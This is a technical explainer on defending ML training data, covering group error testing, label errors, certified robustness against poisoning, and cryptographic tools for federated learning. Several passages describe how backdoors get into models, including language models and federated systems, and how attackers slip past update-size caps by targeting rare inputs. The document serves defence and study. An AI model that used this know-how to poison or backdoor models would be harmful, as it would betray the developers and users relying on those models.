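In its 2026 test of live facial recognition, the National Physical Laboratory recorded only seven false alerts at a threshold of 55, all involving the same three volunteers. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, and the laboratory classed the system as equitable at that setting. At a threshold of 50, it recorded 21 false alerts and the differences were significant, with false alert rates of 2.67% for Black women and 0.52% overall.

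If "no significant difference" counts as a pass, a small test is easier to pass than a large one. A safer rule is to set a maximum error rate and require the upper end of each group's margin of error to fall below it. British police guidance suggests fewer than one false alert per 1,000 people in most situations. Scaled to a watchlist of 18,000, the laboratory's result for Black women at threshold 55 is about one false alert per 1,200 people, which is within that limit. But the upper end of the margin is roughly one in 400, so the system would fail the safer rule until a larger test narrowed the margin.

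### Wrong labels in the test data

Wrong labels in a test set distort a model's measured error rate because they can cause correct answers to be counted as errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten standard test sets for wrong labels. An algorithm flagged labels to which a trained model gave a low probability. Five paid workers then reviewed each flagged item, or each item in a sample of them for the two largest sets. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs, had 2,916 errors among 50,000 labels, or 5.83%. These are minimum figures because the workers didn't look for errors the algorithm had missed.

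*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports higher error rates for the same ImageNet labels: 11.1% are wrong according to one complete relabelling and 15.7% according to another. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. Of the images that all 66 standard classifiers in the study got wrong, 61% were mislabelled according to the first relabelling. An operator who collects a model's worst failures may therefore be collecting mislabelled examples.

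In the spam example, the filter missed 24 of the 200 Portuguese messages. Suppose 12 of those were legitimate messages that a worker with poor Portuguese had labelled as spam. The filter was right to let them through, so it missed only 12 of 188, or 6.4%, and most of the gap disappears. Portuguese speakers should check the 24 apparent misses and a sample of the apparent successes, since wrong labels can also hide real errors.

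Test sets for language models have the same problem, and the number of errors found depends on the judge. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined 450 suspicious pairs of chatbot answers from a test set of 8,552. One model judged 191 of the labels wrong, at least two of three models agreed on 118, and all three agreed on only 38. In the cybersecurity tests, Berriche and colleagues used an automated checker, which confirmed that 238 of 998 suspicious answers (23.8%) were wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) adds that developers often build new test sets from old ones, so one wrong label can spread to several.

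### No agreed reference population

The choice of reference can change the result more than the software does. Using a lower threshold of 0.7, the National Physical Laboratory calculated who would appear as the top false match under three assumptions about the people the police search for:

| People searched for | Black women among false matches | White men among false matches |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers from each group | 37% | 4% |
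| In proportion to the census | 15% | 16% |
| In proportion to arrests | 9% | 29% |

The police know roughly whom they search for, but a general-purpose language model may serve schoolchildren, programmers and hospitals in a hundred countries. Its developer could reasonably compare the data with the world's population, with internet users or with paying customers. The developer can avoid choosing among these populations by publishing the error rate for each group and task. Each customer can then weight those rates by each group's share of its own users, as in the calculation that changed 5.14% to 5.7%. For security, the worst group's error rate matters more than any average, because an attacker chooses which inputs to send.

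### Recording who belongs to which group

Measuring error by group requires knowing each person's group, which is often sensitive information. The volunteers in the British tests gave consent and stated their own ethnicity. About 132,000 members of the public walked past the cameras, but the National Physical Laboratory held no identifying data on them and discarded their alerts. This protected their privacy, but the group error rates therefore came from 401 volunteers rather than from the people the police scan.

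Group labels are also imprecise. Buolamwini and Gebru used skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and change over time. A dermatologist assigned the skin types from the photographs. Labelling people from photographs works for face datasets but not for a spam filter or a loan system. A company can instead recruit a panel of consenting users, or have an outside body hold the group labels and return only error rates. Cryptographic proofs can also show some facts about a dataset's make-up without revealing the records.

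### Reweighting and synthetic data

The obvious fix for a missing group is to collect more real examples from it. This takes time, and an attacker who knows what the company is looking for could supply the examples. New sources therefore need the same provenance checks and screening as the old ones.

Reweighting makes the existing examples from an underrepresented group count for more. If Portuguese makes up 2% of the training data and 10% of real mail, each Portuguese message gets a weight of 5 and each other message a weight of about 0.92. The weighted shares now match real mail, but the company has no new information about Portuguese spam. Any faults in those 200 messages also count five times as much. An attacker who planted 20 of them would control 0.2% of the records but 1% of the total weight.

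Synthetic data fills the gap with examples written by a model. That model may represent the group poorly, for the same reason the original dataset did, and it can introduce new errors. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes faults in a set of medical calculations that GPT-4 had helped to label. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have confused two blood proteins, haemoglobin and albumin, and produced a physiologically impossible value. In another, faulty code counted part of a coma score twice. A company that trains a spam filter on synthetic Portuguese messages should still test it on real ones, because a test on synthetic messages only measures how well the filter handles text written by a model.

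### Checking again after deployment

Drift can make a representative dataset unrepresentative, so the company has to repeat the tests. It can compare each week's incoming mail with the training data without labelling anything. Measuring error requires labels, which should come from staff who read a random sample of mail for each group rather than from the "not spam" button, which spammers can manipulate.

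Separate miss rates for each group help explain a change in the overall rate. If the Portuguese share of spam rises from 2% to 10%, the overall miss rate rises from 5.14% to 5.7% even though the filter performs as well as before on each group. If the miss rate for Portuguese spam rises from 12% to 20%, the content of the mail has changed, an attacker has found the gap, or retraining has damaged the filter.

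Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Testing twenty groups every week at the 5% significance level would produce about 52 false alarms a year even if nothing had changed. A 0.25% level would reduce that to two or three, but small changes would take longer to detect.

Checks in real use can contradict earlier tests. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* describes a study in which 188 actors walked past live police cameras. The system identified about half of those on the watchlist, whereas the National Physical Laboratory had measured 89% for the same technology at a threshold of 55. The system was also significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly, a difference the laboratory had not found significant. One possible cause is overtraining on Black faces, so adding data on a group does not always close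 a gap.

Four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, although only a quarter of the participants were. If everyone had been equally likely to be misidentified, four or more of the six would have been Black about 4% of the time. Six people are too few to measure the difference in error rates, but the police considered the evidence strong enough to pause the cameras. They worked with the supplier to review the results and update the software, revised their procedures, and later said they were confident enough to start using the system again.

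## Certifying that a few bad records cannot change the result

Some poisoned records will get past any filter, so a developer can also train a model to limit the influence of a few bad records without identifying them. A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a prediction stays the same if at most a stated number of training records change.

Let D be the training data, x an input, and f_D(x) the prediction for x after training on D by a fixed method. The prediction has a certificate of size r if

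f_D′(x) = f_D(x) for every dataset D′ that differs from D in at most r records

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) counts each added or removed record as one difference. Altering a record counts as two, because it removes the old version and adds a new one.

D is the data the developer has, which may already contain poisoned records. If an attacker added at most r records, the clean dataset is one of the D′ in the definition, so the model would have made the same prediction without the attack. This holds for any attack of that size, including ones not yet invented, whereas a filter's catch rate comes from tests on known attacks. But a certificate doesn't identify any bad records, and it covers only one input, so each email needs its own certificate.

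### Partition aggregation

Levine and Feizi's method trains many models on separate parts of the data, so that each record can influence only one of them:

1. Choose the number of groups, k, and a rule (a hash function) that turns each record into a number. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values. Divide the number by k and use the remainder to choose the record's group.
2. Train one model on each group, using no data from the others.
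3. Give the input to all k models and count each prediction as one vote.
4. Return the answer with the most votes, using a fixed rule to settle ties.

The rule in step 1 must depend on the record alone. If it used the record's position in the file, inserting one record could move all the later ones into different groups and change every model. Training must also be repeatable, because the guarantee depends on an unchanged group producing an unchanged model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the records in each group and fix the random seed, the number that determines the random choices during training. They also corrected an existing program that scaled images using constants calculated from the whole dataset. One bad record could have affected every model through those constants.

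Suppose the email company trains 50 models to sort mail into "spam", "legitimate" and "newsletter". For one message, 32 models vote for "spam", 14 for "legitimate" and 4 for "newsletter", and ties go to "spam". The certificate is

r = (32 − 14) ÷ 2 = 9

rounded down if necessary. Adding or removing a record changes one group. In the worst case, that group's model switches its vote from "spam" to "legitimate", which reduces the lead by two. After nine such changes the vote is 23 to 23, and the tie rule keeps the answer at "spam". A tenth change makes it 22 to 24. If ties went to "legitimate", the certificate would be 8.

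The nine changes are additions or removals. Altering a record may move it to a different group, which affects two models and reduces the lead by four, so the same vote covers only four altered records.

### Wrong answers, flawed data and larger attacks

A certified prediction can be wrong. If all 50 models have learned too little about Portuguese spam, they may all classify a fraudulent message as legitimate, and their unanimous vote produces the largest possible certificate. Dividing the data can make such gaps worse. If a dataset of 10,000 messages contains 200 in Portuguese, each of the 50 models trains on about four of them.

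A certificate doesn't show that the original data was sound. It compares the results of training on two nearly identical datasets, and a skewed sample or a large batch of wrong labels would affect both.

The certificate also doesn't limit how many records an attacker can change. The spammer who submits 500 false reports would put about ten in each group and could influence all 50 models. The certificate for nine changes would still be mathematically correct but wouldn't cover his attack. The company needs a separate reason to believe that an attacker can't exceed r, such as a cap on reports per account.

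The company could also group records by source. If all the reports from one account go to the same group, that account can influence only one model however many reports it submits, and the guarantee in the example covers nine dishonest accounts. A few hundred fake accounts would still defeat it. Grouping by source is more useful for bought datasets and labelling firms, because the company can check the suppliers' identities. The method depends on accurate provenance records.

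Screening can reduce the number of records the certificate has to cover. If a filter removes 225 of 250 poisoned records, only 25 remain, and a lead of 50 votes is enough. The combined result is only an estimate, because the filter's catch rate is itself estimated. The filter must also evaluate each record separately. If it compares records with each other, as clustering does, poisoned records can change which clean ones it removes, and those changes also count towards r.

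Customers who did not see the training must also trust the supplier's account of it, unless the supplier can provide a cryptographic proof.

### The accuracy lost by dividing the data

With k models, the largest possible certificate is k/2. More models raise that limit but leave less data for each. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on handwritten digits (MNIST, 60,000 training images), photographs (CIFAR-10, 50,000) and German traffic signs (GTSRB, 39,209). The median certificate is the largest number of added or removed records at which at least half of the test images were correctly classified and certified.

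| Dataset | Models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

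Digits are easy enough to learn from 20 examples per model, but photographs need more. With 1,000 models, each learns ten categories from about 50 photographs, and the vote is wrong more than half the time. The certificates are somewhat pessimistic because they are calculated as if an attacker could choose a different set of records for each test image, when a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them.

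The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn general image features from the whole collection and use only its own group's labels. With 1,000 models, this version classified 89.02% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly and had a median certificate of 392 changed labels.

Linked records are harder to divide into groups. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) examines models that learn from networks of connected items. When an attacker can change both labels and connections, the data can typically be divided into only about ten groups, and the method certifies hardly any predictions against even one change.

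Partition aggregation treats one bad record as enough to change a model's vote, which is too pessimistic for a model trained on thousands of records. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many labels an attacker would have to change to switch each model's vote, then find the fewest changes that would overturn the majority. On CIFAR-10, ten models analysed this way withstood up to 26.5% more changed labels, in the median, than 1,000 models analysed under the one-record assumption. A strong certificate may therefore not require hundreds of models. However, the main result covers only changed labels and uses infinitely wide neural networks, an idealisation that is easier to analyse than a real network.

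Such improvements may have a limit. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of poisoned records any method can tolerate for a given case is roughly the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples needed to learn that case. If that is true, partition aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided each model learns as efficiently as possible from its data. The conjecture would also explain why digits are easier to protect than photographs.

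### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing hides the attacker's changes among random ones. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies it to changed labels. In principle, the developer trains many models, each on a copy of the data with some labels flipped at random, and takes the majority answer.

Suppose there are two labels and each one flips with a probability of 40%. If an attacker changes one label, the probability of any particular noisy dataset changes by a factor of at most 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. If only 0.1% of the noisy models disagree with the majority, then after r changed labels the share that disagrees is at most

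0.1% × 1.5^r

This is 44% for 15 changed labels and 66% for 16, so the certificate covers up to 15 changed labels. More noise brings the factor closer to 1 and could allow a larger certificate, but it also makes the labels less informative. The published method gets tighter bounds than this simple one. It uses linear classifiers, for which it can calculate the average result exactly without training thousands of models.

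Smoothing greatly reduced accuracy on MNIST. Levine and Feizi, who compared it with their own method, report that it classified fewer than 60% of the digits correctly and could not certify most of them against 200 changed labels. On CIFAR-10, its median certificate was 175 changed labels.

Differential privacy provides a similar guarantee. It is a property of training methods that restricts how much a model reveals about any one person's record. Training usually achieves this by limiting each record's effect on the weights and adding random noise. Changing one record can then multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. According to *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022), the factor for k changed participants is e^(kε), plus a small allowance for rare failures.

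Ignore that allowance and suppose that 10% of possible training runs give a different answer from the majority. The majority is safe as long as

10% × e^(kε) < 50%

This covers 16 changed records at ε = 0.1 but only one at ε = 1. Covering 250 would require an ε below 0.0065, which would mean adding far more noise than developers normally accept.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker changes the input as well as the training data. If an email contains a trigger, an ordinary certificate guarantees that the model gives the same answer as it would have after training on clean data. It doesn't guarantee that the answer would stay the same if the trigger were removed from the email. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) provides a single certificate that covers both changed training records and small changes to the input. The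 experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Tracking every possible result of training

Another approach leaves the training method largely as it is and calculates how far an attacker could have moved the weights. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, replace each weight with a range. At the start of training, the range contains only the weight's initial value. For each batch, the program calculates the smallest and largest gradient that an attacker could cause, then updates both ends:

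new lower end = old lower end − step size × largest gradient

new upper end = old upper end − step size × smallest gradient

If a weight starts at 2.0, the step size is 0.1 and the gradient could be anywhere from 1 to 3, the weight after the step is between 1.7 and 1.9. After the last batch, a prediction is certified if every combination of weights within the final ranges gives the same answer.

The ranges are wider than necessary because they assume the attacker can shift every weight as far as possible at once, which no single set of bad records could do. The excess builds up with each batch. Useful certificates often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. If the attacker can insert arbitrary records, the developer also has to cap each record's influence, which can reduce accuracy.

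Sosnin and colleagues tested this on a small image network that classified retinal scans as normal or abnormal. They retrained only its final dense layer, in batches of 6,000 scans. Half of each batch showed a condition new to the model and might have been poisoned. With up to about 600 wrong labels per batch, retraining still provably improved the model's accuracy. That limit is per batch, so it isn't comparable with Levine and Feizi's counts for a whole dataset. When the two methods were compared on MNIST with changed labels, this one never beat partition aggregation, but it needed only one model instead of 3,000.

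*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes the excess by describing the attack, training run and test as one optimisation problem. A yes-or-no variable for each record shows whether the attacker has changed it. A solver searches for the most damaging attack while lowering a proven upper limit on the damage any attack could do. The certificate is exact when the worst attack found does as much damage as that limit allows.

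This takes so much computation that the tests used models with a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training records. On a set of 100 artificial data points, the solver proved the exact answer within an hour only when five or fewer labels were changed. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. For larger attacks, the upper limit was still valid but less precise. The certificates also assume a fixed random seed and a fixed order of records. The method uses ordinary training, so it does not reduce the model's accuracy. Its main use now is to show how much other certificates underestimate a model's robustness. For example, the range-based methods could not guarantee any correct predictions on these small datasets.

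### Language models

In an experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. To resist 250 added documents, partition aggregation needs a lead of 500 votes, and therefore at least 500 separately trained models that all agree. Resisting 250 altered documents would require a lead of 1,000 votes.

Training 500 models doesn't necessarily take more computation than training one, because each is trained on only 1/500 of the data. The bigger drawbacks are weaker models and slower answers. Dividing 260 billion tokens into 500 groups leaves 520 million for each model. At 20 tokens per weight, that is enough for a model with 26 million weights, while the full dataset is enough for one with 13 billion. The developer also has to run all 500 models to produce each answer.

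Fine-tuning is more manageable, because the models can all start from the same pretrained model. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, divided 50,000 examples of a model choosing software tools into 500 groups of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of the roughly billion-weight model OLMo-2-1B on each group. For the median test case, an attacker would have to add or remove at least 249 examples to change the tool selected by the vote. Ghitu and Wicker describe this as resistance to poisoning 0.5% of the data, but they count replacing an example as two changes, so the figure for replaced examples is about 0.25%.

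The vote selected the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker give no figure for a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so the accuracy lost by dividing them is unknown. Running the models one after another on a single GPU increased the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would bring it back down but take much more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the vote about six times faster, but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

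Longer answers are harder to certify because changing one token can change everything after it. Small differences in wording split the vote if the models vote on whole sentences, while voting on each token makes every model wait for the others before continuing. Ghitu and Wicker tested token-by-token voting on chatbots with 20 groups of training data. On average, they could guarantee that about the first six tokens would stay the same with one changed record, but only half a token or less with nine. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round of voting between the two leading answers, which raised the guarantee for nine changes to about one token.

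Ghitu and Wicker argue that an operator often needs to rule out only a particular harmful answer, which takes fewer votes. In the spam example, ten changes could turn "spam" into "legitimate", but it would take 15 to turn it into "newsletter", which has only four votes. For the chatbots, they could rule out a chosen harmful reply for an average of eight or nine tokens after nine changes.

Voting may also help against attacks too large for the certificate to cover. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the chatbots' training data, a backdoor worked up to 48.9% of the time in a single model but at most 5.73% of the time with 20 models voting. Part of the difference may come from shorter training, since each of the 20 models trained for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000.

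These certificates cover only the data used for fine-tuning. The 500 tool-choosing models started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted during pretraining could affect all 500 votes. No published method appears to certify the pretraining data of a large language model. A developer who fine-tunes someone else's model can therefore certify their own examples, but for what the model learned before fine-tuning, they have to rely on the supplier's records and on tests of the finished model.

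## What encryption protects and what it leaves open

Screening a dataset, testing it group by group and checking its origin all require someone to look at the data. Hospitals, banks and phone owners often can't let outsiders do that. Encryption tools let them store data, send it and train a shared model on it without showing it to anyone. Each tool gives a precise guarantee against a particular kind of attacker, but none checks whether a record is true.

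### Encrypted files

Encryption in storage protects a file from someone who steals the disk, and encryption in transit protects it from someone who intercepts it on the network. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), the American edition of guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre helped write, recommends the AES-256 cipher for both. Neither kind of encryption protects the data from people who have the key or can log in to a program that has it. The engineer who maintains the email company's database of spam reports can read and edit the reports as if they weren't encrypted.

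Encrypting a file to keep it secret doesn't by itself prevent someone from changing it. Some forms of encryption combine each bit of the file with a secret bit and store 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ. Suppose a label in the file is 1, meaning "spam", and the secret bit is 0, so the stored bit is 1. An intruder who knows where the label is stored can change that bit to 0 without reading the label or knowing the key, and the label will then decrypt to 0, "not spam".

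Authenticated encryption protects a file from undetected changes by adding a short tag calculated from the key and the contents. In the definition used in *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021), decryption returns either the original message or an error. An outsider can therefore destroy the file but can't alter it without causing an error. They may still be able to replace it with an older version that has a valid tag, unless the system also checks version numbers. Unlike a digital signature, the tag doesn't show whether the sender or the receiver wrote the file, because both hold the same key.

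### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with numbers it can't read. The example below is a miniature version of Regev's encryption, which Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, use to add up model updates. To encrypt a number x with a secret key s, the owner picks a random number a and a small random error e, then calculates

c = a × s + e + 100x

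and keeps the remainder after dividing by 1,000. The owner sends a and c. With the key s = 7:

x = 2, a = 31, e = 1 gives c = 217 + 1 + 200 = 418

x = 3, a = 52, e = −2 gives c = 364 − 2 + 300 = 662

A computer without the key adds the two messages and gets a = 83 and c = 1,080, which leaves a remainder of 80 when divided by 1,000. The owner subtracts 83 × 7 = 581 from 80 to get −501, adds 1,000 to get 499, and rounds to the nearest hundred. The result is 500, which stands for 5, the sum of 2 and 3. Real systems use long lists of large numbers as keys, since anyone could guess a key of 7.

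The owner gets the sum without revealing the numbers to the computer, but can't be sure that the computer did the right calculation. The property that allows calculation on encrypted numbers also makes them easy to tamper with. Anyone who adds 100 to the first message, turning 418 into 518, changes the hidden 2 into a 3. The owner needs authenticated encryption to protect the messages in transit and a separate proof to check the calculation.

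Training a model also requires multiplication. Fully homomorphic schemes can multiply, but the hidden errors grow with each operation, and keeping them small takes much more computation. The NSA guidance warns that the computation required may limit the use of privacy-preserving techniques in general.

### Why a false input is not a breach

In secure multi-party computation, several organisations calculate a result together without showing each other their data. Suppose three hospitals want to know their total number of infections. A hospital with 12 cases splits that number into three random-looking shares, such as 61, 85 and 66. These add up to 212, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 100. The hospital keeps one share and sends one to each of the others. When all three have done this, each hospital adds up the shares it holds and announces the result. The three results together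 give the total. Anyone holding only two shares of a number can't learn anything about it.

Cryptographers define security here by imagining a perfectly honest helper. Every party gives the helper its input in private, and the helper calculates the agreed function f and returns the answer. A protocol is secure if an attacker can do no more harm in the real protocol than he could with the helper. But the helper can't look inside a hospital to see how many infections it had. If the last of n parties is dishonest and enters x′ₙ in place of its true number xₙ, the definition guarantees that the others receive

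f(x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, x′ₙ)

Suppose the true counts are 12, 20 and 8, and the first hospital enters 2 to protect its reputation. The total is then 30 instead of 40. Under the definition, the protocol has still worked correctly, because 30 is the sum of the numbers entered and nobody learned anyone else's count.

The parties can agree to accept only inputs with a valid signature, such as laboratory results signed by the laboratory, and check the signatures inside the computation. This stops the hospital from altering the results, but it requires more computation, and the answer then depends on the laboratory's honesty.

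The word "secure" also covers guarantees of different strength. Some protocols protect only against participants who follow the rules but try to learn extra information from what they receive, not against those who break the rules to change the result. Others withstand cheating but let a cheating participant stop the calculation. A buyer should ask which kind of attacker the security proof assumes, and consider what the result itself reveals. For example, if two hospitals learn their average, each can work out the other's number.

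### Masks that cancel out

Federated learning trains one model on data that stays with its owners. A central server sends the current model to the participants, called clients. Each client trains it on local data and sends back an update, a list of changes to the weights, and the server adds the average update to the model. A hospital's patient records, for example, never leave the hospital, but its updates can still reveal them. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter et al., 2021) cites work in which researchers reconstructed clients' private data from updates.

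Secure aggregation hides the individual updates and shows the server only their sum. *DisAgg* (2026) describes the first practical protocol, which Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, a mask, which one of them subtracts from its update and the other adds. Suppose hospitals A, B and C each have an update of +1 and keep only remainders after dividing by 100. A and B share the mask 40, A and C share 25, and B and C share 70:

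A sends 1 − 40 − 25 = −64, or 36

B sends 1 + 40 − 70 = −29, or 71

C sends 1 + 25 + 70 = 96

The server adds 36, 71 and 96 to get 203, which leaves a remainder of 3. This is the correct sum because each mask was added once and subtracted once. If a hospital loses its connection, its masks no longer cancel, so the server collects stored shares from the other hospitals and uses them to remove those masks. In large groups, each client shares masks with only a few others, which keeps the number of messages manageable.

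The secrecy fails if nine of ten hospitals share their updates with the server, which can then subtract them from the total and read the tenth hospital's update. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) describes another attack, in which a dishonest server sends particular clients an altered model that makes their updates easier to extract. Clients can guard against this by comparing hashes of the models they received before continuing.

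### Ten hospitals and one false update

Now suppose ten hospitals train a model together. For one weight, nine of them send +1. The tenth, which an attacker controls, sends −19. The server sees only the total:

9 × 1 − 19 = −10

The average is −1, so the weight moves in the opposite direction to the updates from nine of the hospitals. Anyone who could see the individual updates would notice the −19. But no one could detect it from the total of −10, because ten honest hospitals that each sent −1 would produce the same total.

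*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) showed that one participant could replace the shared model with a backdoored one by enlarging its update, and that secure aggregation provably prevents anyone from spotting unusual updates. It also argued that removing this secrecy wouldn't solve the problem, because honest participants have different data and their updates vary widely. A children's hospital, for example, may send unusual updates because its patients are younger than those at other hospitals.

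*SAFELearning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) proposed a compromise in which the server sorts clients into random groups and sees each group's total. If the ten hospitals form five pairs, four pairs total +2 and the attacker's pair totals −18. The server can leave out that pair, but this also discards one honest hospital's update. A total for two hospitals also reveals much more about each than a total for ten, so the groups have to be large enough to protect privacy but small enough for an attack to show.

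### Proving that an update is small

Another solution is to cap the size of each update. With a cap of 2, the attacker can send at most −2 and the average becomes

(9 × 1 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.7

The attack has reduced the average from 1 to 0.7 but no longer reverses it. For a whole list of changes u₁ to u_d, one common measure of size is

‖u‖ = √(u₁² + … + u_d²)

and another is the largest single entry, ignoring its sign. The server can't measure either one on a masked update, so the client has to prove that it respects the cap. A zero-knowledge proof can do this without revealing the update.

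The proof must cover the masks as well as the update. If hospital C in the earlier example used 75 for the mask it shares with B, and B used 70, the server would get 8 instead of 3 even though every update was +1. Lycklama and colleagues point out that the original protocol guaranteed privacy but not a correct sum when clients cheat in this way. In RoFL, each client sends a cryptographic commitment to every number in its update and proves that the numbers lie within the allowed range. The server can add the commitments without opening them, which lets it check that the masks cancel.

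In EIFFeL, each client splits its update, and a proof that the update follows the rules, into shares and sends them to the other clients, who verify the proof together without seeing the update. The system can enforce any public rule expressible as additions and multiplications, and the server adds up only the updates that pass. In a test with 100 clients, a tenth of them malicious, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits in 2.4 seconds per round. The model was as accurate as one trained without an attack.

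ACORN commits to an entire update with a single value of 256 bits, which greatly reduces the amount of data sent. Bell and colleagues compared how much each client has to send per round, assuming that at most 5% of clients cheat and 5% drop out:

| System | 100 clients, 10,000 numbers each | 1,000 clients, 262,144 numbers each | Can drop invalid updates and continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No encryption | 31 KB | 705 KB | Yes |
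| Masks without a size check | 45 KB | 1,030 KB | No |
| RoFL | over 2 MB (estimate) | over 51 MB | No |
| EIFFeL | 94 MB | 240 GB (estimate) | Yes |
| ACORN-detect | 47 KB | 1,032 KB | No |
| ACORN-robust | 365 KB | 1,350 KB | Yes |

The comparison comes from ACORN's developers, but the gaps are too large for a modest bias to explain. The entry for RoFL is open to dispute. Lycklama and colleagues say that its server discards any update with a failed proof, while both Bell and colleagues and Ma and colleagues classify it as unable to guarantee a result when clients cheat. Without that guarantee, one hospital could stop the training by sending an invalid proof in every round.

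### What checked aggregation costs now

For 1,000 clients, ACORN-robust takes between 9 and 13 rounds of communication to calculate a single sum, and the server has to wait for slow clients in each round. Armadillo (Ma and colleagues, November 2025) takes three rounds. It calculated a sum up to 8.9 times faster than ACORN-robust, though each client did about 1.6 times as much computation. Armadillo assumes that the server follows the protocol, so it doesn't protect privacy against a server that cheats.

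This overhead is manageable for small models. In ACORN-detect, a standard laptop needed less than 80 seconds to process an update of 250,000 numbers and prove it was within the cap. At the same speed per number, an update for a model with 13 billion weights would take about 48 days. A hospital could use a faster machine or update only a small part of the model, but checking every weight of a large language model in every round is far from practical.

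The figures also cover only the aggregation of client updates. Each client still trains on its own unencrypted data, which is the main reason federated learning needs so much less computation than training under homomorphic encryption.

### Size and direction

A cap limits how far an update can move the model but not which way. Both +2 and −2 satisfy a cap of 2. If m of the ten hospitals are dishonest and send −2, the average is

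((10 − m) × 1 − 2m) ÷ 10 = (10 − 3m) ÷ 10

With four dishonest hospitals the average is −0.2, so the attackers control its direction even though the other six hospitals are honest. With a cap of 1, it would take at least six attackers to do this, but the cap would also reduce the updates of any honest hospital that had more to teach the model.

Lycklama and colleagues tested caps on update size with handwritten digits and photographs. Without a cap, one client could plant a backdoor in a single round by multiplying its update by 30 for the digits or 100 for the photographs. A suitable cap prevented this and also stopped an attacker who took part in every round and tried to make the model read ordinary 7s as 1s or classify green cars as birds. The cap hardly reduced the model's accuracy on other images. Choosing it takes care because honest updates shrink during training. Setting it at 1.5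 times the median size of the clients' updates worked well, and the median is hard for a few dishonest clients to shift.

The cap failed when the attacker chose rare inputs. An attacker who took part in every round made the model read half of the 7s with a crossbar, a style common in Europe, as 1s after 75 rounds. Making the model label half of the photographs of one airline's planes as trucks took 500 rounds. Attacks on common images succeeded less than 10% of the time throughout. Adding a small pattern of pixels to those images made them rare, and attacks on them began to work too.

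In the hospital example, suppose one weight matters only for a disease that none of the nine honest hospitals has seen. Each round, they send 0 for that weight and the attacker sends −2, so the average update is −0.2. The honest hospitals send nothing to reverse this change, so after ten rounds the weight has moved by −2. The same weakness lets a few emails determine how a spam filter treats a rare word.

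Lycklama and colleagues consider such slow attacks unlikely in practice. A service with millions of phones randomly selects a small number for each round, so an attacker would have to control more than 1% of all the phones to take part regularly. This is a good argument for phones, but it doesn't apply to ten hospitals, which all take part in every round.

EIFFeL could also enforce a rule about direction, such as requiring each update to agree roughly with a public reference update. An attacker could still pass by submitting an update that agrees on common cases and is harmful only on rare ones. The rule might also reject updates from a hospital with unusual patients, whose data is often what the model most needs. Contracts, inspections of local data and tests of the model after each round are likely to achieve more than a stricter rule when the participants are ten known institutions.

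### Protected hardware

Confidential computing protects data while a program is using it. The program runs in a secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, which is an isolated part of the processor, and the processor encrypts the program's memory. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that this can keep a cloud provider from seeing what its own machines are computing. The method needs much less computation than homomorphic encryption because the processor works on unencrypted data inside the enclave.

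The enclave can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that it ran the code the customer wanted. Before sending the key to its data, a hospital can check that the attestation matches a program it has reviewed. This gives the hospital evidence that the right calculation took place, which encryption alone does not provide. Attestation could also ease the conflict between secrecy and integrity, because the ten hospitals could send their updates to an enclave whose program examines each one, throws out the −19 and releases only the total. A false update that looked normal would still pass, and the attestation would correctly show that the approved program had processed it.

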